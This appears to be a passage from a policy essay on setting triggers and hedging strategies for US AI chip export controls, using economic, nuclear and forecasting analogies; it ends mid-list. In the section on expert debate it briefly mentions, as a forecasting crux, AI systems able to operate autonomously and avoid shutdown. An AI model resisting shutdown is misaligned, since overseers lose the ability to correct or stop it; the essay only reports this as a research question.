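The difficult part is getting people to believe that a government will keep to its own rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can have good reason to break its rule even if it is well informed and its goals never change. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody lived on a flood plain, but people build houses there because they know the government will protect any that are built.

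Suppose living on the flood plain is worth 10 to the owners, a levee costs taxpayers 15, and floods would do 30 of damage without one. Once the houses exist, the government builds the levee, since 15 is less than 30. Society ends up 5 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build a levee, nobody would move in and society would avoid that loss. Each decision was the best one available at the time, but the result was still bad because people acted on what they expected the government to do later.

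The same thing could easily happen with chip exports. Washington might tell a partner that it will cut off any data center that leaks chips to China. But once American companies have put $20 billion into the site, a cutoff would hurt them too. The partner can foresee this, so it may guard the chips carelessly.

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can fix different responses to different conditions in advance. A trigger is a rule of this kind, and Moolenaar's 10-to-1 compute rule is an example. To make a trigger credible, Congress could put it in a statute, or officials could make the action the default, so that it happens unless someone senior signs a public explanation of why it shouldn't.

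### What happened to the labs' promises

AI companies have already tried this with if-then commitments. In the basic form given by Karnofsky (2024), if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can accept such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and 16 companies had said they would produce something similar.

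The companies have since weakened some of these promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. By 2026 Anthropic had made any pause conditional on its rivals pausing too. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts roughly this. A promise to pause is easy to make when the pause is years away, but very hard to keep once competitors are close behind. The companies also wrote the rules, could revise them, and judged for themselves whether they had crossed the thresholds. Some revisions may have been sensible, since the early thresholds were vague and nobody had tried to apply them. But a government should expect the same pressure on its own commitments. The newsletter Transformer reports that a group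 of prominent researchers wants a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. Someone other than the regulated companies would need to judge when those conditions hold.

### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it wouldn't raise its interest rate above 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) listed three "knockouts" that would end the promise early:

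- The Bank thought inflation would more likely than not be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- The public stopped expecting inflation to stay near its 2% target.
- Low rates seriously threatened the financial system and regulators couldn't contain the danger.

Reaching 7% would lead the Bank to reconsider its policy, not to raise rates automatically.

Carney (2013), the Bank's governor, told the finance minister that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. Three months later the Bank brought its forecast forward by 18 months, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) shows that unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, about six months after the announcement and far sooner than even the revised forecast.

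Unemployment was a good statistic for the Bank to choose because it is stable, widely understood and rarely revised. But the Bank used it as a stand-in for spare capacity in the economy, and the two diverged. According to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), almost half a million more people had found work while productivity had hardly improved, and spare capacity was still 1% to 1.5% of GDP. So the Bank replaced its unemployment threshold with broader guidance, which analysts called confusing (Johnstone, *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, 2014). The Bank's interest rate didn't rise above 0.5% until August 2018.

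I would not call this a complete failure, one might say, if a threshold's only job is to force a review.

The option to reconsider saved the Bank from an automatic and badly timed rate rise, but it also meant that the Bank's promise lasted only half a year. A trigger for AI could go wrong in the same way, for instance if models handled much longer tasks while research at the labs hardly sped up. It would also need knockouts. For example, a trigger for chip denial might lapse if smuggled chips became as cheap in China as legal ones are elsewhere.

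### One year from a bomb

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a vague fear measurable by using breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran's breakout time was two or three months before the deal. Negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

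Inspectors can't observe breakout time directly, but they can measure what determines it. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes very roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges did about one unit a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, so making enough for a bomb would have taken about a year. It also limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, because starting with partly enriched material would have shortened that time.

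International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits. The measure worked well, but it couldn't bind the next American president, who withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and by 2024 American officials put breakout time at a week or two.

A similar limit on AI chips, which can also be counted, would weaken over time because algorithms keep improving, whereas physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival whose chips would need a year to train a dangerous model today could train it on the same chips in only two months if it started a year from now.

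### Allowing for delay

The one-year limit was really an allowance for delay, and any trigger needs one. Suppose a new rule takes nine months to have an effect: two to confirm a reading, three to draft the rule and four for companies to comply, as most had under the Diffusion Rule. If the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for AI time horizons, it doubles 2.5 times in those nine months and grows 5.7-fold. The trigger therefore has to sit at under a fifth of the threshold. In general,

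trigger = threshold × 2^(−delay / doubling time).

| Delay before a rule has an effect | Trigger as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% |
| 3 months | 56% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 9 months | 18% |
| 12 months | 10% |

Time horizons are a poor trigger by themselves, but they show how early a trigger must be set. If officials set the threshold at 160 hours, about a month of skilled work, a nine-month delay means the trigger must be set at 28 hours. The best public models are already at 27 hours. The measured horizons could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, and to guard against that error, a government would have had to act at 12 hours.

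The growth rate may change as well. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the trigger would drop to 8% of the threshold.

Officials also tend to underestimate how long they will take to act. London needs its new barrier arrangements by 2070, and the original Thames plan left the decision until 2050. The 2023 update moved the decision to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval.

A very low trigger will produce many false alarms, because many trends stall long before they reach a threshold five times higher. One remedy is to draft the rule beforehand, which would cut the delay from nine months to six and raise the trigger from 18% to 31%. Another is to take only steps that require little effort at the low trigger, such as briefing allies, and leave the ban itself for a higher one. The Thames planners similarly reserve land for defenses they may never build.

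### A sample table

*Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* recommends deciding who should monitor what, when and for whom. The table below illustrates this for five indicators, but the numbers would need much more work before anyone used them.

| Indicator | Source | Trigger | Action | Review date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up research at the leading US lab | Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models | Two teams each find a speed-up of at least 2.5 times | Issue tighter rules on model weights and rented compute, using a text already on file | March 2027, then quarterly | The president |
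| Lag of the best Chinese model | CAISI's private tests | Under three months in two rounds of tests | End license requirements for models that Chinese ones match | March 2027, then quarterly | Commerce secretary |
| Price of smuggled Nvidia servers in China | Investigators' quotes from dealers | Under 10% above the legal price in Singapore for six months | Lift chip controls unless better enforcement restores the gap within six months | June 2027, then twice a year | Commerce secretary, after notifying Congress |
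| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Engineers who take apart new Huawei chips | Most sampled chips contain memory from a Chinese factory | Re-estimate within 60 days how much chip controls achieve | June 2027, then twice a year | Head of BIS |
| AI's ability to follow US submarines | The Navy's own tests | AI follows two or three submarines for several days | Change patrols, add decoys and restrict exports of undersea sensors | June 2027, then twice a year | Navy secretary |

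Two of these triggers would loosen controls. If every trigger tightened them, the table could only make policy stricter, whatever the evidence. The people who measure are mostly separate from the people who decide, so that an agency that wants a sale can't also supply the measurement that would justify it. Sullivan and Feldman would give much of the measuring to the intelligence agencies.

### Objections

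Anyone affected by a trigger has a reason to distort the measurement. A lab that wants to export can play down its progress, and one that wants protection from Chinese competitors can exaggerate it. Private tests help, and so do sources whose interests conflict. A smuggler's quoted price is fairly good evidence because the smuggler wants to make a sale and doesn't care about export thresholds.

If Washington publishes its triggers, Beijing learns what to hide, but classifying them would forfeit most of the benefits of committing in advance, because neither partners nor voters could tell whether officials kept their word. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the indicators and the actions, keep some measurement methods secret, and give the full text to the congressional intelligence committees.

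Exact thresholds can also be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies, as Moolenaar's 10-to-1 limit is. Officials could instead set a range, acting automatically outside it and using their judgment within it. AI Frontiers adds that a government bound to get the ratio wrong should err toward the less harmful mistake. It should set a cautious ratio if letting too many chips through is worse, and a looser one if needlessly hurting American companies is worse.

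A rival may also stop just short of the line. Nvidia designed the A800 to do that, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60%, below the roughly 90% that counts as weapons-grade. Stopping short is harmless if the line is in the right place and crossing it takes a long time. But enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%, so Iran could have reached 90% in days or weeks. Limiting how quickly a rival could cross the line therefore works better than limiting how close it may come.

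Signposts can't cover events that nobody thought to list. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans, even though officials could see many of the underlying trends. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington in much the same way. A table of triggers therefore needs a provision for calling a review early, and someone with the authority to use it.

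## Why analysts and governments disagree about the thresholds

Officials trying to agree on triggers may disagree about the facts, which measure counts, what an observation implies, or how bad each mistake would be. It helps to know which, because better data can resolve only some of these disagreements. A better count of Huawei's chips could end an argument about the company's output, but officials would still have to decide how many lost sales to accept to reduce a military risk.

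### Four sources of disagreement

The four disagreements affect different parts of the threshold rule for denial, which is to deny when p > C/(C + eL). Here p is the probability that AI is a weapon, L is the loss if a rival gets it, e is the share of that loss that denial prevents, and C is the loss from needless denial.

| Disagreement | Example | What it changes | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
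| Facts | How many AI chips Huawei makes | Mostly e | Better data |
| Which measure counts | Model quality or industrial robots | The choice of indicator | Agreeing first on what the danger is |
| What an observation implies | Whether high test scores mean faster research | p | Predictions made before the result |
| How bad each error is | Lost sales or a stronger rival army | C and L | Bargaining or a vote |

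People often choose measures that fit their existing view of AI. According to Rogelberg (2026), Stanford's AI Index shows China close behind the United States in model performance and ahead in patents, publications and the rollout of robots. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity could reasonably conclude that China is winning, while someone worried about cyberweapons would look at hacking tests, where Chinese models trail by months. The bank JPMorganChase sees the same split between the two countries, with the United States betting on the most advanced systems and China on adoption and on building AI into physical products. Experts at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk and preferred to watch for AI that automates much of research, works alone for long periods or changes military outcomes.

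Even people who accept the same measure can draw opposite conclusions from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. Some panelists thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived, so governments would act soon. Others thought companies' own restraint made government action less necessary.

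Some disagreements about p are only apparent. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others that nobody has seen. If people are asked how confident they are of rolling a star, they could answer 1/6, counting only the star they know about. If they are asked whether a star could come up, they might answer 4/6, counting the three unseen sides as well. Similarly, an official who puts p at 17% may be counting only the danger that the evidence supports, while a colleague who says 67% may be including everything the evidence can't rule out.

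Finally, two analysts can agree on every fact, make no mistakes and still set different thresholds because they weigh the harms differently. Suppose a commerce official and a defense official both put p at 20%, think denial would avert half the loss, and agree on which companies would lose sales and which Chinese weapons would improve. The defense official considers the military harm nine times as bad as the commercial harm, so C is 10, L is 90 and the threshold is 10/(10 + 45), or 18%. The commerce official considers it four and a half times as bad, so L is 45 and the threshold is 10/(10 + 22.5), or 31%. With p at 20%, the defense official should deny and the commerce official should sell.

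Their triggers would differ too. If both started with p at 5%, the defense official would act on evidence about 4.2 times as likely under the weapon picture as under the alternative, while the commerce official would need a ratio of about 8.4. Under the ratios assumed earlier for research speed-ups, the defense official would act when AI made research about three times as fast, and the commerce official would wait until it was nearly five times as fast.

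### What happens when experts argue it out

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether discussion could bring experts closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

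The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 started at 25% and ended at 20%, while the skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

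The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The one that would narrow the gap most was whether the evaluator ARC Evals, now METR, would find that AI systems could operate autonomously, including by avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

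This suggests that a few signposts may not settle the argument. But the sample was small, and the study's funder had helped choose the worried participants. The question also covered a 77-year period, and officials deciding about chip exports for the next three years might find signposts that resolve more of their disagreement.

A large gap in probabilities doesn't always matter for policy, either. If skipping a precaution would be 1,000 times as bad as taking it needlessly, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of needing it is above about 0.1%, and both groups should take it. One participant argued similarly that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

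FRI now surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which helps show whether they have changed their minds. In separate surveys of AI researchers, the median date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to progress or continuing a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

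*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. On the rating scale, 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. The new AI models released in those nine months may have narrowed the disagreement more than eight weeks of debate did in the other study, but the questions differed between the two studies and most panelists moved by less than a point.

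Experts have also underestimated progress on tests. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only about five problems. Still, a government that scheduled its reviews by the median forecast would probably have held them too late.

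### Disagreeing about consequences

Experts who expect the same AI progress can still expect very different economic results. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and how much the US economy would grow under each. About 84% of the variation in the 2030 growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

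The last figure is so small partly because economists expected fairly similar growth in all three scenarios, with medians of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Disagreement about the pace of AI can't matter much if the pace hardly changes the outcome. It would matter far more in a debate about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists may have imagined different AI systems when they read "rapid", which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

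The survey also suggests that policy views depend heavily on things other than forecasts. The public's growth forecasts differed only modestly from the economists', but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from 2025, is the clearest attempt to find a test that both sides of the AI debate would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, wrote it with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Several of the six had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

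Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They disagreed about what high scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can do very well on programming tests and still be unable to replace a programmer, while *AI 2027* treats some of the same tests as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research.

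This is a serious problem for signposts, because if both pictures predict the same score, seeing it shouldn't change p. But Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Research feedback is therefore one of the few indicators that both sides accept as relevant, so governments have good reason to spend more on measuring it than on tracking benchmarks. METR's measurements at Anthropic have already changed the *AI 2027* side's forecasts.

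Another approach is to look for shared aims instead of shared forecasts. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their future, and that this requires enough stability among rival powers. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation from Fudan University, highlighted the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". That common interest is real, but it doesn't settle any threshold, because each government may think that the other's lead would foreclose its future.

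### Why governments hide what they know

In theory, honest discussion should settle arguments about p. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates must agree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that people rarely start with the same probabilities, and that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates known. Rival governments often don't want to reveal theirs.

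In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that two rational states should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength to a war, because war destroys things that both value. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so both would be better off with any deal that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90.

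Now suppose the weaker state has a secret weapon that raises its own chance of winning to 50%. It will refuse any deal worth less than 40. The stronger state doesn't know about the weapon, so it still demands at least 70. Those demands add up to more than 100, so no deal is possible. The weaker state can't fix this by announcing that it is strong, because a state without the weapon would say the same thing. Proving that it has the weapon might show the rival how to defend against it.

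Fearon's other explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, this is the greater danger with AI, because a state that expects to become far stronger can't credibly promise not to use its power later.

Export thresholds create similar incentives, and the wording of a rule determines whether a rival gains by hiding its capabilities or exaggerating them. A rule that tightens controls once China's compute passes 10% of America's gives Beijing a reason to hide chips, while one that lifts controls once Chinese chips are good enough gives it a reason to exaggerate their quality. The United States also has reasons to hide what it knows. If the Navy found that AI could track Chinese submarines, it would keep this secret because China would otherwise change its patrols. Beijing therefore can't conclude from American silence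 that the United States lacks such a capability.

Officials should discount statements that a rival would probably make even if they were false. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a Chinese factory can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. If Beijing would certainly announce a real success, but would also have a 70% chance of announcing one if the factory had failed, an announcement should raise their estimate only to 26%. They would learn much more by taking apart new Huawei chips.

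Admissions of weakness deserve more trust, but they can also be self-serving. In March 2026, leading Chinese chip executives publicly described their country's chipmaking equipment industry as too "small, fragmented, and weak" to overcome American controls. That hardly helps Beijing argue that the controls are futile, but the executives were calling for a national effort to build up the industry, so they had a reason to stress its weakness.

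In Kreps and colleagues' collection on the AGI race, political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals is more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could make both sides safer by shortening the period of uncertainty. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely, and Fearon's theory suggests that it would.

### Interests inside a government

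Agencies within a government estimate C and L differently. Commerce officials hear from exporters and see the lost sales, while defense and intelligence officials would take much of the blame if a Chinese weapon surprised them. Each agency is likely to favor the threshold that protects it from the mistake it would be blamed for. Intelligence agencies may also have the best evidence about a rival but be unwilling to share it widely because that could expose their sources.

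The H200 sales show that such differences can affect policy even after the president has decided. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that by early February 2026, weeks after Commerce issued its rule, the State Department was holding up licenses and pushing for tighter conditions. A trigger is a weak commitment if one department can stall what another has announced.

Companies disagree in equally predictable ways. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argue that selling older chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American software. Anthropic warns the United States against "squandering our advantage" in compute. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. They may well believe what they say, but officials should check their arguments and give little weight to the mere fact that they hold these views.

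### The debate in China

Chinese commentators have been arguing about the same chips. Wang and Delach reviewed state media and other influential publications and found a debate over whether to prioritize faster progress now or independence later.

The argument for buying Nvidia's chips is that China has the ideas and engineers but lacks compute. In July 2025, an interview in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* acknowledged that the Nvidia chip China could then buy wasn't good enough to train the largest models. *Securities Times* reported that the H100 and H200 were still better for heavy training. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the H200.

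Chinese opponents of buying Nvidia's chips gave several reasons. *Economic Daily* argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening couldn't repair the distrust that erratic American policy had created. *People's Daily* asked how China could trust the chips without convincing proof that they were secure. Other writers feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, or that programmers would find it ever harder to switch from Nvidia's CUDA software the longer they used it. The *People's Daily* interview warned specifically about CUDA, so Chinese commentators had noticed the dependence Huang and Sacks were hoping for.

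We can describe this choice with a threshold too. Let B be China's gain from buying American chips if the supply lasts, D its loss if Washington cuts off the supply after companies have come to rely on it, and q the probability of a cutoff. Buying is the better choice when

q < B/(B + D).

If B is 20 and D is 60, China should buy only if it thinks the chance of a cutoff, q, is below 25%. The H20 ban of April 2025 gave Chinese planners good reason to raise their estimate of q, and allowing sales again three months later did little to lower it. American officials who want China to depend on their chips therefore need a reputation for steady supply, which is hard to keep while setting triggers for cutting China off.

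Beijing has tried to get some of the benefits of both importing advanced chips and making its own. It authorized three large companies to buy 400,000 H200s and considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with each order, while supporting its own chipmakers with as much as $70 billion.

Chinese security experts also see the controls themselves as a threat. A risk report from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, draws on the judgments of dozens of specialists. It lists technology decoupling and tensions in the Taiwan Strait among the foreseeable, high-probability risks, and treats a partial collapse of the AI bubble as less likely but very damaging. None of this shows what China's leaders think in private, since state media have the same reasons as officials to exaggerate or conceal.

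### Partners who dislike both denial and dependence

Many partner countries care less about whether AI is a weapon than whether they can count on their supplier. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that the Diffusion Rule's three tiers damaged American relations with other countries and pushed them to make their chip supplies more resilient. It also thinks AI's value now lies in wide use because the gains from current methods are leveling off. The rapid progress of 2026 has undermined that premise, but a country could worry about being in the second tier even if gains aren't leveling off.

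Buying American doesn't remove the worry, since the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models applied even to citizens of close allies.

Few of these countries can supply themselves instead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, predicts that middle powers will struggle to make credible bids for technological independence. Even those that share Washington's fears about China have reason to oppose a low American threshold for denial, because they would bear part of C and have little say in choosing the threshold. An American promise not to extend the China controls to them without warning might win more of their support than any argument about p.

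### What has narrowed disagreement elsewhere

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute about a threshold by measuring nuclear tests together. A 1974 treaty banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded that limit. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same reading meant a smaller explosion. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The results helped the two governments agree on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

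AI progress is harder to observe from outside than an explosion. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, would make military systems recognizable. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. However, a government could still run an unmarked system in secret.

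A more modest joint project would test models that are already public. CAISI and DeepSeek reached very different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trailed American models. American and Chinese testers could agree on a new set of tasks, run them separately on the same open-weight models and compare results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret. They would learn how much of the difference between the two estimates came from the choice of tests, though they would learn nothing about unreleased models.

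Predictions made in advance can also expose weak arguments. CSET set up Foretell to make rival expert predictions easier to compare by breaking broad scenarios into specific questions with near-term answers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organization would make machines before 2030 that print chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light on at least 90 wafers an hour. It asked a similar question about an older type of machine, with a deadline of January 2026. RAND compared the crowd's answers with those of an expert workshop. Both groups named similar factors, and the workshop was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). The forecasting site has since closed, so some other body would have to track the results until 2030.

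The wording of such questions can determine whether an event counts. Two days after FRI's panel finished forecasting when a major government would restrict a model's release, the US government issued its order on the Anthropic models. FRI didn't count the order because the models had already been released. If a government had worded its trigger the same way, its officials would have spent June arguing about whether the order met it.

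Even good tests rarely make people give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many had learned when each side's theory held. Similar knowledge would be useful to officials who think AI may be a weapon in cyberspace but more like electricity elsewhere.

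Governments would find it harder than scholars to forecast publicly whether controls will work, because a diplomat who admits that controls are working, or that they aren't, weakens their position in the next negotiation. Academics and retired officials from the United States and China could make such forecasts more freely. Each government could also ask its own agencies to record predictions in secret and check them a year later. Each would then learn which of its own advisers to trust, though this wouldn't bring the two governments closer to agreement.

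## Strategies that hedge between the two pictures of AI

A government whose advisers disagree about whether AI is a weapon still has to decide what to sell. It can act on one picture and accept the damage if that picture is wrong, or it can hedge by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under both.

### What counts as a hedge

Suppose a government can choose among three policies. The figures are invented and separate from those in earlier examples.

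| Policy | Loss if AI is a weapon | Loss if AI is a general-purpose technology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Diffusion | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 25 | 12 | 25 |

A policy's regret is how much more it loses than the best policy for whichever picture turns out to be true. Here the best policy always loses nothing, so each regret equals the loss. The minimax regret rule, usually credited to Leonard Savage, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the hedge, with a largest regret of 25.

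The rule ignores probabilities, which is a serious weakness. If p is the probability that AI is a weapon, the average losses are 30(1 − p) for denial, 100p for diffusion and 12 + 13p for the hedge. The hedge has the lowest average loss only when p is between about 14% and 42%. When p is 2%, the hedge loses about 12 on average, compared with 2 for diffusion. When p is 60%, it loses about 20, compared with 12 for denial.

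Without the hedge, the government should switch from diffusion to denial at a probability of 23%. At that point, diffusion and denial each have an expected loss of about 23, compared with 15 for the hedge, so hedging helps most there.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that would never be chosen can also change which strategy is chosen. Suppose someone proposes a crash government program that would gain 10 if AI is a weapon and lose 100 if it isn't. The best possible result under the weapon picture is now a gain of 10, so the hedge's largest regret rises to 35, while denial's stays at 30. Denial therefore replaces the hedge as the minimax-regret choice, even though neither strategy has changed. Officials who have even a rough range for p should compare average losses instead.

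A compromise is a hedge only if its average loss is lower than those of both denial and diffusion at some value of p. This is true when its loss under the weapon picture divided by diffusion's 100, plus its loss under the general-purpose picture divided by denial's 30, is less than 1. The hedge above scores 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. A compromise that loses 60 and 25 scores 1.43, so denial or diffusion is better whatever p is. An export rule could easily fail this test if it let through enough chips to help a rival's army but annoyed customers enough to drive them to Huawei.

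Indecision does badly on the same test. A government that spends half its time on each policy might lose 50 under the weapon picture and 15 under the general-purpose picture, for a score of exactly 1, and any losses from switching would push the score higher. Even this understates the loss, because the rival keeps the chips it has already bought when exports close.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

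In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, plan for eight futures instead of two. They ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will AI be "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and eventually limited?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it mean to imitate American breakthroughs and sell them cheaply?

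Each combination of answers is a world with its own policy.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Export controls | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | As tight as officials can enforce, across the whole chip supply chain | Secondary, with allies mainly helping to stop evasion |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and key talent | Selective, through secure access for allies and partners |
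| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has its own chips and software, otherwise a way to buy time | The main contest if China has its own chips and software |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice, though Washington might try to block others during a brief lead | Spread American systems before China fills the gap |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Worthwhile if they don't hinder sales elsewhere | Aggressive, at home and abroad |
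| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Keep critical parts of the industry at home | Welcome partners, but put safety ahead of speed |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Less useful and sometimes harmful | A core aim of foreign policy, including open or widely licensed models |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

World 1 is closest to the weapon picture, and Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might need a second Manhattan Project there. World 3 shows why a dangerous technology doesn't always call for denial. AI is just as powerful in that world, but rivals copy it quickly, so the priority is to protect networks, infrastructure and public health against attacks that will come anyway.

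One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so a plan for World 2 has to include a plan for World 1. American policy also affects which world applies, since tighter export controls make it harder for China to catch up.

Rivals may find it easier to catch up in some parts of AI than in others. Sullivan and Feldman note that rivals might copy a model easily but struggle to reproduce the hardware and skills behind it. This was roughly the case in late 2026, when Chinese models were months behind but Chinese chip production was a few percent of America's. Officials would do better to assess how easy it is to catch up in models and in chips separately, which would probably lead them to be stricter about chips.

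The essay is much less clear about when to move from one world's policy to another's, and Sullivan and Feldman attach no numbers to their guidance. It tells officials to pick the world they think most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, guard against the worst worlds even if those are improbable, and have a plan ready for all eight. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment, and officials would propose changes when a different world began to look most likely.

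A government that waits to change strategy until another picture looks most likely could also wait too long. Given the losses in the first table, it should give up diffusion once the probability of the weapon picture reaches 14% and adopt full denial at 42%, even though it still thinks the general-purpose picture is more likely at both points.

A base case can be hard to identify, too. Suppose an official gives superintelligence a 30% chance, hard copying 50% and a Chinese race 60%, and treats these as independent. World 1 then has only a 9% probability. Worlds 5 and 7 are the most likely, at 21% each, but export controls are valuable in World 5 and may backfire in World 7. The official would do better to add up each policy's losses across all eight worlds. The eight plans would also be more useful if each had its own signposts and triggers.

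### Other strategies for an uncertain future

Officials can also start from what they want instead of what they expect. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND paper, offer six archetypal strategies and several "no-regret" steps. A summary written by ChatGPT, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists the aims of the six:

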